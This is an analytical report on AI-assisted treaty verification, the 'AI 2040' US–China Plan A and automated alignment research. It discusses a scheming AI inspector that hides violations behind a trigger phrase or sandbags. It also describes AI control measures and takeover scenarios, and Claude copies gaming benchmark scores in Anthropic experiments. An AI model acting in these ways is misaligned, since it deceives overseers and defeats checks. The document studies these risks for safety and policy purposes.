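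*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program meant to find the largest number in a list, where the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program can answer 0 and pass.

Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no formal statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only more basic properties, such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof linked to a separately defined specification. A proof without that link can still be meaningful, and the method's designers hadn't aimed for it, but the acceptance rate alone is very misleading. The researchers then tested their own system, which always includes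 the link. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs now take less work, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and modelling the system. For a treaty, writing the specification is partly a conceptual problem. Programmers could specify "no training run above 10²⁴ operations", though they would have to decide what counts as a single run. They would have much more trouble specifying "no research that makes AI more capable". If an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, people have to check the specification themselves.

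Proofs also rest on assumptions about the computer. Ten AI agents built a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent, which didn't know the code was verified, attacked it with more than 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified part but found one in the software that Lean programs run on. It also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

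The test supports both sides. Attackers found the flaws without needing to know anything about the builders' motives, which fits the argument from checkability. But a government that relied on the proof alone would have missed the flaws.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains why proofs need this kind of backup. A person can confirm a bug report by checking one case, but a formal proof covers every case, so a single mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker can undermine it. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it, but they still depend on a model of the processor and of Linux.

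A chip lock needs even more checks beyond a proof about its code, because the proof doesn't show that the lock will hold if the owner drills into the chip, interferes with its power supply or feeds it false readings. Engineers have to test for those attacks physically, and they can test only for the ones they think of.

People also have to check AI's work, and AI can produce it much faster than they can review it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If the same share of the rest were real, nearly 2,000 of them were false alarms, and nobody knew which. Repairs are slow too, as Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities by November and knew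 of fixes for 629. An AI that flagged thousands of suspicious records in data centres could leave inspectors with a similar backlog.

### An inspector that hides violations

The most direct objection is that a compromised inspection system could hide the violation it should detect. Ordinary tests are good at finding careless errors. If an AI misses one violation in ten at random, and people plant 30 violations in its test records, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. But a scheming AI might find all 30, then ignore a real violation whenever a certain phrase appears in the records. Even 30,000 planted violations wouldn't expose it unless at least one included the phrase.

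An AI inspector that reports only yes or no is especially hard to check, because the people who receive the answer can't see the reasons for it and so can't tell a false "yes" from a true one. The restriction protects the host's secrets. An AI that sends one answer a day can leak at most 365 bits a year, less than 50 characters of ordinary text.

A scheming AI would have a motive to cheat when building verification tools, because effective restraint could stop it from gaining power, just as alignment research could. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A team that attacks a chip lock may find its weak points, but it can't learn from the attack whether the AI withheld a better design. According to the roadmap, AIs that build security systems must be either under control or too weak to plausibly scheme. Carlsmith would use possible schemers only for work that people can evaluate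 very reliably, with other precautions in place, and only until they can rule out scheming.

Governments have some defences, if their rivals accept them. They can test an AI inspector on mock sites where everyone may see the records and its reasoning. They can compare its reports with evidence that no AI has handled, such as a site's electricity consumption. They can also use two inspectors. A pair that each miss 10% of violations independently would together miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model with the same blind spots would still miss 10%.

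A simpler defence is to let AI build the tool but not run it. Engineers can study a finished program for months and prove some of its properties, and it will behave the same way on a given input next year. An AI inspector that reads messages and decides what looks suspicious is much harder to verify and predict. Ordinary software can do less, though. It can count operations or compare two copies of a model, but it probably can't tell from a company's emails that the staff are planning a secret training run.

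### Dangerous tools and long service

Some restraint work would give an AI dangerous tools. Carlsmith's list includes hacking techniques for shutting down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, AIs in the armed forces that enforce an agreement. The roadmap suggests that building robot armies might be particularly easy to verify. But people can see whether a robot works without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. Surveillance has a similar problem, because an AI that searches for secret data centres would learn where to find unmonitored computing power.

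Governments can leave out much of this, since an AI doesn't need weapons to design a seal or compare records, and people can decide how to respond to a violation. Alignment research has its own dangers because it involves the subjects that worry Yudkowsky, such as human psychology and computer security. Carlsmith thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because today's leading AIs already learn about these subjects from the internet. Designing a chip lock also involves computer security, though little psychology, while an AI that looks for hidden projects has to understand how people deceive inspectors.

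Restraint may also have to last for decades, and governments would depend on their AI-built tools throughout. If an inspection system has a 2% chance each year of failing unnoticed, it has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. Governments would find it hard to replace a faulty lock in millions of chips. They could let engineers update the lock remotely, but then anyone who gained control of the updates could switch it off.

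The people enforcing a halt wouldn't necessarily need a more capable AI inspector every year. They could keep using a version they had tested thoroughly, and the halt would also slow the improvement of any AI that violators could use against it. Handing alignment research to AI also means relying on AI for a long time, because each generation of AIs aligns the next and people may never take control back.

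A bad inspector may also be easier to recover from than a misaligned successor. If the inspector misses a secret data centre, a whistleblower may still report it, and the governments can shut the site down and replace the inspector. But they have to find out before the people there build a superintelligence.

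## AI 2040's US–China deal and trust between rivals

Inspection tools help only if rival governments let each other use them. *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might agree to this and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this course, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the thinking behind it is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

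### What the two countries agree to

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. The new president could let companies race (Plan D), slow them down by the few months that America's lead allows (Plan C), combine that slowdown with sabotage of Chinese AI (Plan B), or seek a shutdown like the one MIRI wants (Plan S). These letters only partly match Greenblatt's list from 2025. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance, which it does allow in Plan A.

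| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make the deal and stop new training for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AI again, under a limit that both governments raise together |
| Mid- to late 2030s | Development pauses at AI about as good as top human experts, which works on alignment |
| Around 2040 | People hand some of the powers of government to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows |

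The deal begins with counting AI chips. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can watch where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records, or find them in data centres too big to hide. AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move the chips to declared data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

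Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. In the July interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that a crash programme could have the system working in six to 18 months. He put the cost of the first hardware at under $10 billion, and thought monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each later data centre. Governments in more of a hurry could send people to confirm that the chips are switched off. This requires no new technology, but the chips can't serve customers while they are off.

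Data centres that serve customers keep their users' conversations private. Those that train AI publish logs of everything they do, including how they train and try to align each model. Each country regulates its own companies, and can see from the logs what the other's regulator is allowing. Companies that have fallen behind can read the logs too, so AI 2040 expects many of them to catch up.

The deal lets companies keep adding computing power, which would make a new race faster if the deal collapsed. Each side therefore gets the means to destroy the computers the other has built since signing. The chips might be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking its rival's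 home territory.

During the pause in the 2030s, people don't yet assume that the expert-level AIs are aligned. They confine the AIs to data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Under these precautions, as many as billions of AIs work on alignment. They first try to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the harder research.

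In the scenario, people hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. The AIs start building superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander thinks people should let them take until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

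The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

### Relying on the rival instead of the AI

A lab that rushes to hand alignment research to its AIs depends on their having good motives from the first day, because nobody can check most of their work. Under Plan A, people can put off relying on AIs' motives for about ten years by keeping the AIs weak or confined enough that bad motives do limited harm. In the meantime, the US and China each depend on the other to do the same. If China secretly built a misaligned superintelligence, being careful with its own AIs wouldn't protect the US.

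Governments have more experience trusting rival states than trusting AIs. They can count a rival's chips, offer it concessions and threaten it. They can also predict some of its behaviour from its interests, whereas a new AI model may have aims that nobody has seen before. Plan A also makes use of the mistrust between the two countries, because a Chinese AI that monitors an American one has no obvious reason to hide the American AI's misbehaviour. That safeguard fails if both AIs are misaligned and make a deal with each other, as they do in AI 2027.

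### When slowing down pays

Whether a country should slow down depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith illustrates this with a simple race between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the new global order. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two.

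To compare these outcomes, let a world led by your own country be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. Suppose a shared order is worth the average of a world you lead and a world the rival leads, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values then depend on how bad a rival-led world would be:

| Outcome | If a rival-led world is worth 0.5 | If a rival-led world is worth 0 |
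|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

A country that thinks a rival-led world would be half as good as one it led itself should slow down if the rival does, and rush if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. Both do best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing.

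A country that sees no value in a rival-led world does better by rushing, whatever the rival does. If both countries see it this way, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race but gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. With Carlsmith's risk figures, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a rival-led world is worth more than a ninth as much to a country as a world it leads.

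The stag hunt also depends on whether slowing down makes AI much safer. If a rival-led world is worth 0.5 and joint restraint leaves the extinction risk above one in three, rushing alone becomes the better choice again. Rivals therefore have less reason to keep a deal if alignment is so hard that extra time barely helps.

A race could also be worse than the table assumes. If both countries built superintelligence and each alignment effort could fail independently of the other, humanity would survive only 20% of the time. A race would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 from standing aside, so a country that valued a rival-led world at 0.5 should slow down even if its rival didn't. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, and adds that people who don't believe in the extinction risk may race regardless of what others do. For them, building superintelligence alone is worth 1 and sharing is worth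 0.75.

In a stag hunt, one can calculate how much trust each side needs. If a rival-led world is worth 0.5, a country should slow down when it is at least 46% sure that the rival will. If that world is worth only 0.2, the country has to be 84% sure. Even imperfect inspections can therefore change what a government does, but they have to be better the more the two sides dislike each other. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will cheat may cause the race it fears.

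### Whether both sides would want the deal

Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders don't take losing control of AI very seriously and that they expect to overtake the United States in the long run. He thinks they probably won't want a deal as long as they believe both. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly finds that AI as capable as people is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and that Beijing treats AI as a means to other goals. Kokotajlo expects this to change if Chinese leaders see more dangerous incidents, or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because leaders who are ahead tend to think things are fine.

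In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the two sides could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about relative power. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which he thinks are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

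Under Carlsmith's numbers, this bargain could be hard. Rushing alone is worth 0.5 to each country. The deal still carries a 10% risk of extinction, so keeping it is the better choice for a country only if its share of the future is worth at least 0.56. If the future's value were fixed and the winner of a race would take all of it, the two countries would together need 111% of that value for both to prefer the deal.

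Alexander answers that the amount of wealth to share is far from fixed. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, which leaves plenty for everyone. This is a good reply about wealth, but two countries can both get rich and still disagree about which one should be stronger. Kokotajlo points out that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, and he assumes that Chinese spies already get most of the algorithms.

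AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. The players fairly often agree to a worldwide AI shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI has already escaped. About ten of the games began with the two governments already willing to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the governments limited computing power without making research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress, and after a few years a new US administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. The games are weaker evidence than leaders' past actions because they show only what informed people think leaders might do.

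Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation at home, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He would consider requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. Research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this requirement would slow AI progress by 25–50%. If the rivalry is a stag hunt, such a step could help by giving China evidence that the United States means to cooperate. It would also let China catch up, but only a little, because Chinese companies build on American advances and would slow down too.

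### Hidden data centres

Even if both governments want the deal, one of them might hide some of its chips. AI Futures Project analysed a scenario in which China's Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. Smuggling could also undermine the deal even if the Chinese government is honest, because it can't prove that it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where they all are.

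How soon a hidden project could catch up with a paused leader depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to match the leader halves every *h* months, a project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power catches up after *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months. Carlsmith's 2024 figure for *h* is eight months. The MIRI proposal's figure, a threefold fall in the computing power needed each year, is nearly the same rate.

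AI Futures Project's 2026 estimate is much slower. Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. If that were also the time needed to catch up with a paused leader, which isn't quite the same thing, *h* would have to be about 20 months.

| Hidden share of computing power | Halving every 8 months | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 20 months |
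|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 months | 25 months | 66 months |
| 1.5% | 48 months | 46 months | 121 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 50 months | 133 months |

The difference matters for the pause in the 2030s. If the pause lasts five years and algorithms keep improving at the 2024 rate, a hidden project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power catches up in about four years. But the declared data centres keep growing until the pause starts, and inspectors send all new chips there. If declared computing power grows tenfold by then, the hidden share falls to 0.15%, and catching up takes 75 months, which is longer than the pause.

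Algorithms may also improve more slowly under the deal, because Plan A tries to get most improvements from larger training runs. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a secret project with 1.5% of the leading companies' computing power would need 67 years to do what they could have done in one. The scenario's estimate of over ten years, which one reader questioned as too long, therefore already assumes that the project uses its chips far more productively.

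Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs, so a small project would gain less from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10¹⁷ operations in a thousandth of a second, so these experiments are weak evidence about a project of that size.

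Another worry is that somebody might invent a method so efficient that the missing chips would be more than enough. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that large jumps that work on far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. *AI 2040* still treats this danger and the record of earlier agreements as reasons not to wait too long. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, but by Alexander's count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

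Kokotajlo argues that people who fear hidden projects should fear an open race even more. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could probably do it in a few months. If the leaders need years, a small hidden project needs much longer. This is a good argument for a deal, but a deal can still fail if governments become less vigilant while only a hidden project is advancing. Under Plan A, the declared projects also continue, fast enough to stay ahead of anything a rival could have hidden.

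### Approving the next step in front of a rival

Governments can count chips to check whether a training run exceeds the deal's limit. They also have to decide when to raise that limit, which Carlsmith calls greenlighting, and that is harder to do between rivals. A company that wants to build a stronger AI has to show that the AI will be safe. Its evidence may include the AI's design, training methods and misbehavior in tests, and a competitor could learn a lot from all of these. But if only the company's own government sees the evidence, the other country can't tell whether that government checked it properly.

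Plan A's answer is to publish the research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. In Kokotajlo's example, a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns on the job. This ability might make the AI much more capable and break existing alignment methods. Outsiders notice the work in the company's logs within days. If China's regulator lets it continue, American officials can object, bargain or threaten tariffs. Rival companies also have an incentive to point out each other's mistakes, somewhat like opposing lawyers in a court case.

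An AI auditor that reads secret records and gives a yes or no answer would disclose much less. It suits clear rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. But whether the next AI will be safe is a matter of judgement, and a government is unlikely to accept a rival's dangerous project on the basis of an unexplained "yes". Some of Kokotajlo's colleagues thought that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He wanted something stronger, because companies could do what they liked between monthly visits, and experts might disguise dangerous work as harmless alignment research. He also suspects that publication is the part of the plan least likely to happen.

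The strongest practical objection is that nobody can take back a published method. If the deal collapsed, the two countries could destroy new chips, but everyone would still have the algorithms. A reader worried that people could use them to make existing, freely downloadable models dangerous. Hidden projects could use them too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that AI developers followed a mistaken rule for balancing a model's size against its training data until 2022, partly because finding the error took many very large training runs. A small secret project couldn't easily have afforded those runs, but it could have used the published answer without them.

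AI Futures Project hopes that publication will also slow research down, since a company has less reason to look for a better algorithm if it has to share the result at once. But companies can still profit from being first, and another reader noted that Google published the transformer freely in 2017.

Another objection is that publication reveals what a company did but doesn't ensure that anyone responds sensibly. Somebody still has to decide whether missing chips are an accounting error or a secret project, and whether a safety argument is sound or wishful. One critic observed that in the failures *AI 2040* describes, the monitoring works and people explain away what it finds. Inspectors can't verify that a regulator will be honest under pressure. Kokotajlo largely agrees. His greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, probably early on, when they have the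 least experience. He thinks that anyone building superintelligence faces this risk, and that people who find it unacceptable should favour a shutdown.

Carlsmith adds that the right safety standard may change with the state of the deal. If hidden projects are catching up, a government might reasonably approve an AI it would otherwise have delayed. But a government that wants to move faster can also use this as an excuse, because it can always say it suspects its rival of cheating.

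### Threats against the other side's computers

A government that objects to its rival's AI project might also attack it, with or without a deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. When one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because states expect this, they have less reason to try, even without a formal agreement.

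Carlsmith sees this as an advantage, because rivalry between states already produces such threats. But he thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable. It depends, for example, on countries not finding good defences against sabotage. It also gives each government a reason to hide its work from rivals who might attack it, whereas Plan A depends on openness. Sabotage that goes wrong might also start a war.

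To make the threat safer, Plan A has the two countries agree on the targets in advance and put them where destroying them would kill few people. The threat is also meant only to destroy what each side has built since the deal, so that neither is better placed to race than it was before the deal.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains why the world could end up worse off if nobody carries out the threat. The extra computers would act as tinder, making a renewed race far faster than if the countries had never made a deal. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps a month away in 2033. How much damage Davidson expects depends on how dangerous the original race was. If that race was 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of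 computing power would have kept AI progress slow, the extra computers could raise it a lot.

The threat is weaker than a nuclear one because carrying it out would do so much harm to the country that made it. If the United States destroys China's new computers, it should expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy will depend on them. Suppose it would lose a fifth of everything it values this way, and all of it in a catastrophe. It should then destroy the computers only if it thinks China's project has more than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. China could take a 15% risk with everyone's lives and expect no attack. As economies depend more on AI, an attack would do more harm to the attacker, so a rival could take larger risks without expecting one.

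Kokotajlo accepts this. He wants the threat to hurt any country that uses it, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute, and he thinks a world that has had several years to study AI would still be safer than today's. His view is plausible if alignment is going well, but it means the deal protects countries only from projects that frighten them so badly that they would use the threat anyway.

Davidson would instead let companies improve their algorithms but limit new data centres. If the deal failed, companies would need years to build more computers, so a new race would start slowly. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version, partly because governments can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy a chip. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break alignment methods than larger versions of familiar kinds. Extra computing power would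 also help if the safest design needed ten times as much.

### Rivals after a handoff

A company can hand alignment research to AI without any of this bargaining, but rivals will react to the handoff too. The company's AIs might be better than people at dealing with that reaction. To officials in Beijing or Moscow, an American company that gives its AIs control of their own development looks like it is trying to get superintelligence first. Kokotajlo imagines a Russian president who has nuclear weapons and fears that American AI will soon invent a way to stop them. Such a leader might prefer to act while the weapons still work.

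The AIs in a rushed handoff might also sabotage foreign projects, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect, which gives rivals another reason to strike first. A company could keep its handoff secret, but if the news leaked, rivals would have less time to find out whether the AIs were dangerous and more reason to assume they were.

If the AIs prefer to negotiate, their promises must be credible to a rival. China would need to trust the company's staff, the US government and the AIs themselves. It could ask to study a copy of the AI, but that would mean giving China the AI. The company therefore faces the greenlighting problem again, with less time to solve it. The AIs might invent better ways to prove their intentions, but a rival with weaker AI would struggle to tell a real proof from a trick.

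In one of AI Futures Project's war games, AIs at several companies warned that they didn't think they could safely align the next generation and recommended a pause. The advice was good, but the companies didn't trust each other, and the people playing their leaders told the AIs to go faster because their competitors would.

A handoff removes the need for trust between rivals only if the AIs become powerful enough to impose terms on everyone else. Other countries would then have no choice but to trust the AIs and whoever instructed them.

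Plan A's own handoff comes after rivals have developed similar AI and watched each other train it for years. Each country would have some evidence that the other's AIs had no secret loyalties. Alexander expects countries to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle the resulting conflicts through bargaining too complicated for people to follow. Both countries would then depend on the motives of their own and each other's AIs. The deal would have given researchers about ten years to find out whether those motives can be trusted.

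### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments are still far from a deal like this. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* for "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest and pragmatic but vital. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The talks have produced research reports and shared definitions of AI terms, which negotiators would need, but think tank experts can't make commitments for their governments.

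Official agreements on AI have been broad. In November 2023 the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks, but set no limits on what anyone could build. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. Neither step commits the United States or China to declare its chips or admit the other's inspectors.

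American and Chinese companies are also at odds over distillation, which means training an AI on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Kokotajlo lists distillation, public information, leaks and spying among the ways Chinese AI benefits from American work.

The dispute affects Plan A in two ways. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, the United States could slow both countries down by slowing itself, and would risk less by going first. But the plan would require American companies to publish their training methods for everyone, and companies that object to rivals copying their models are likely to resist.

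There may be little time to settle this. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to build, someone has to start by the end of 2027 at the latest to have it ready by then. Companies and governments could do much of this work without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that governments pay for prototypes now and warn companies that future data centres may have to include the equipment.

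## Automated alignment research and AI-assisted coordination: which comes first

AI could help the United States and China negotiate and police a slowdown, and it could also do the alignment research that a slowdown is meant to allow time for. Whichever becomes useful first can make the other easier. If AI helps governments agree early, they can have limits and inspectors in place before AI does most AI research. If AI gets good at alignment research early, labs can use it to build more trustworthy AIs, which rivals might accept as mediators or inspectors.

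An AI that can run alignment experiments can usually run other AI experiments too, so automating alignment research first would probably speed up AI development and leave less time for talks. An AI that helps diplomats find a compromise would speed up development much less.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. The strong model scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a result of 75% scores 0.75.

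Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. The copies of Claude scored 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because it could invent its own methods while the humans only tuned existing ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, that Claude could submit answers for scoring as often as it liked, which let it adapt its methods to the test.

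Claude developed the methods on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot answers is better, and they worked less well elsewhere. Its best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the result improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also found that Claude's ideas tended to exploit quirks of the models and data it was working with.

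Giving each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot. Without different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as much as the humans. In a rushed handoff, a lab would rely on thousands of copies to divide the work, and extra copies add little if they all have the same idea.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that corrects some safety failures with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this much further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read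 earlier research, propose ways to train a small model, try each for about half an hour and build on whatever scored best.

On all ten failures, Claude's top method also improved the model's score on a test Claude had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, Claude closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one.

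For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and Claude overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed an average of 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The humans also couldn't see their results and try again, whereas Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring was also harsh on first attempts, because a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on any one of several tests. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, let AIs search for methods,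 and then refine the best ones.

Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher. Five copies working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Copies that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as those that chose their own.

In a trial closer to what a lab would need in a handoff, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, because a weaker AI improved a stronger one at commercial scale. But Anthropic didn't test whether such improvements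 last through extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test.

Claude also cheated. In the April experiment, some copies worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On mathematics, one copy ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose whichever answer was most common. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and Claude found new ones after they tried to block them. In August, a monitoring AI found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its cheating in its reasoning. Later models may not do this, which would make their cheating harder to catch.

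Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that AIs can't game. AI seems much worse at designing tests than at having ideas, judging by the useless tests that models designed for METR.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the broader goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

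In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day its human researchers worked. Little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI expects the same system to do both AI research and alignment research. If that is right, companies will build automated alignment researchers largely as a by-product of automating AI research, which they have commercial reasons to do. AI for treaty negotiation has no comparable commercial demand.

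### From the Habermas Machine to trade talks

The best-known early experiment in AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. A team led by Google DeepMind published it in 2024. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election among the drafts. The participants rank the leading drafts, criticise the winner and receive a revised version.

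The study had 5,734 participants, all in the UK, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, but the AI took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators took several minutes. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

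Some of the preference may have come from a belief that the AI was neutral. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how much its designers' choices affected the results. Rival states would probably lack this source of trust, since Chinese officials, for example, have little reason to assume that an American AI is neutral.

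Later researchers tried AI mediation in a real conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* how they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank, from April to July 2024. AI helped the participants write joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84% of each side agreed with the final set. That is an impressive level of agreement during a war, but the participants were already working for peace and could endorse a statement without giving up territory or weapons. Because this was a case study, it also can't show how much of the agreement was due to AI.

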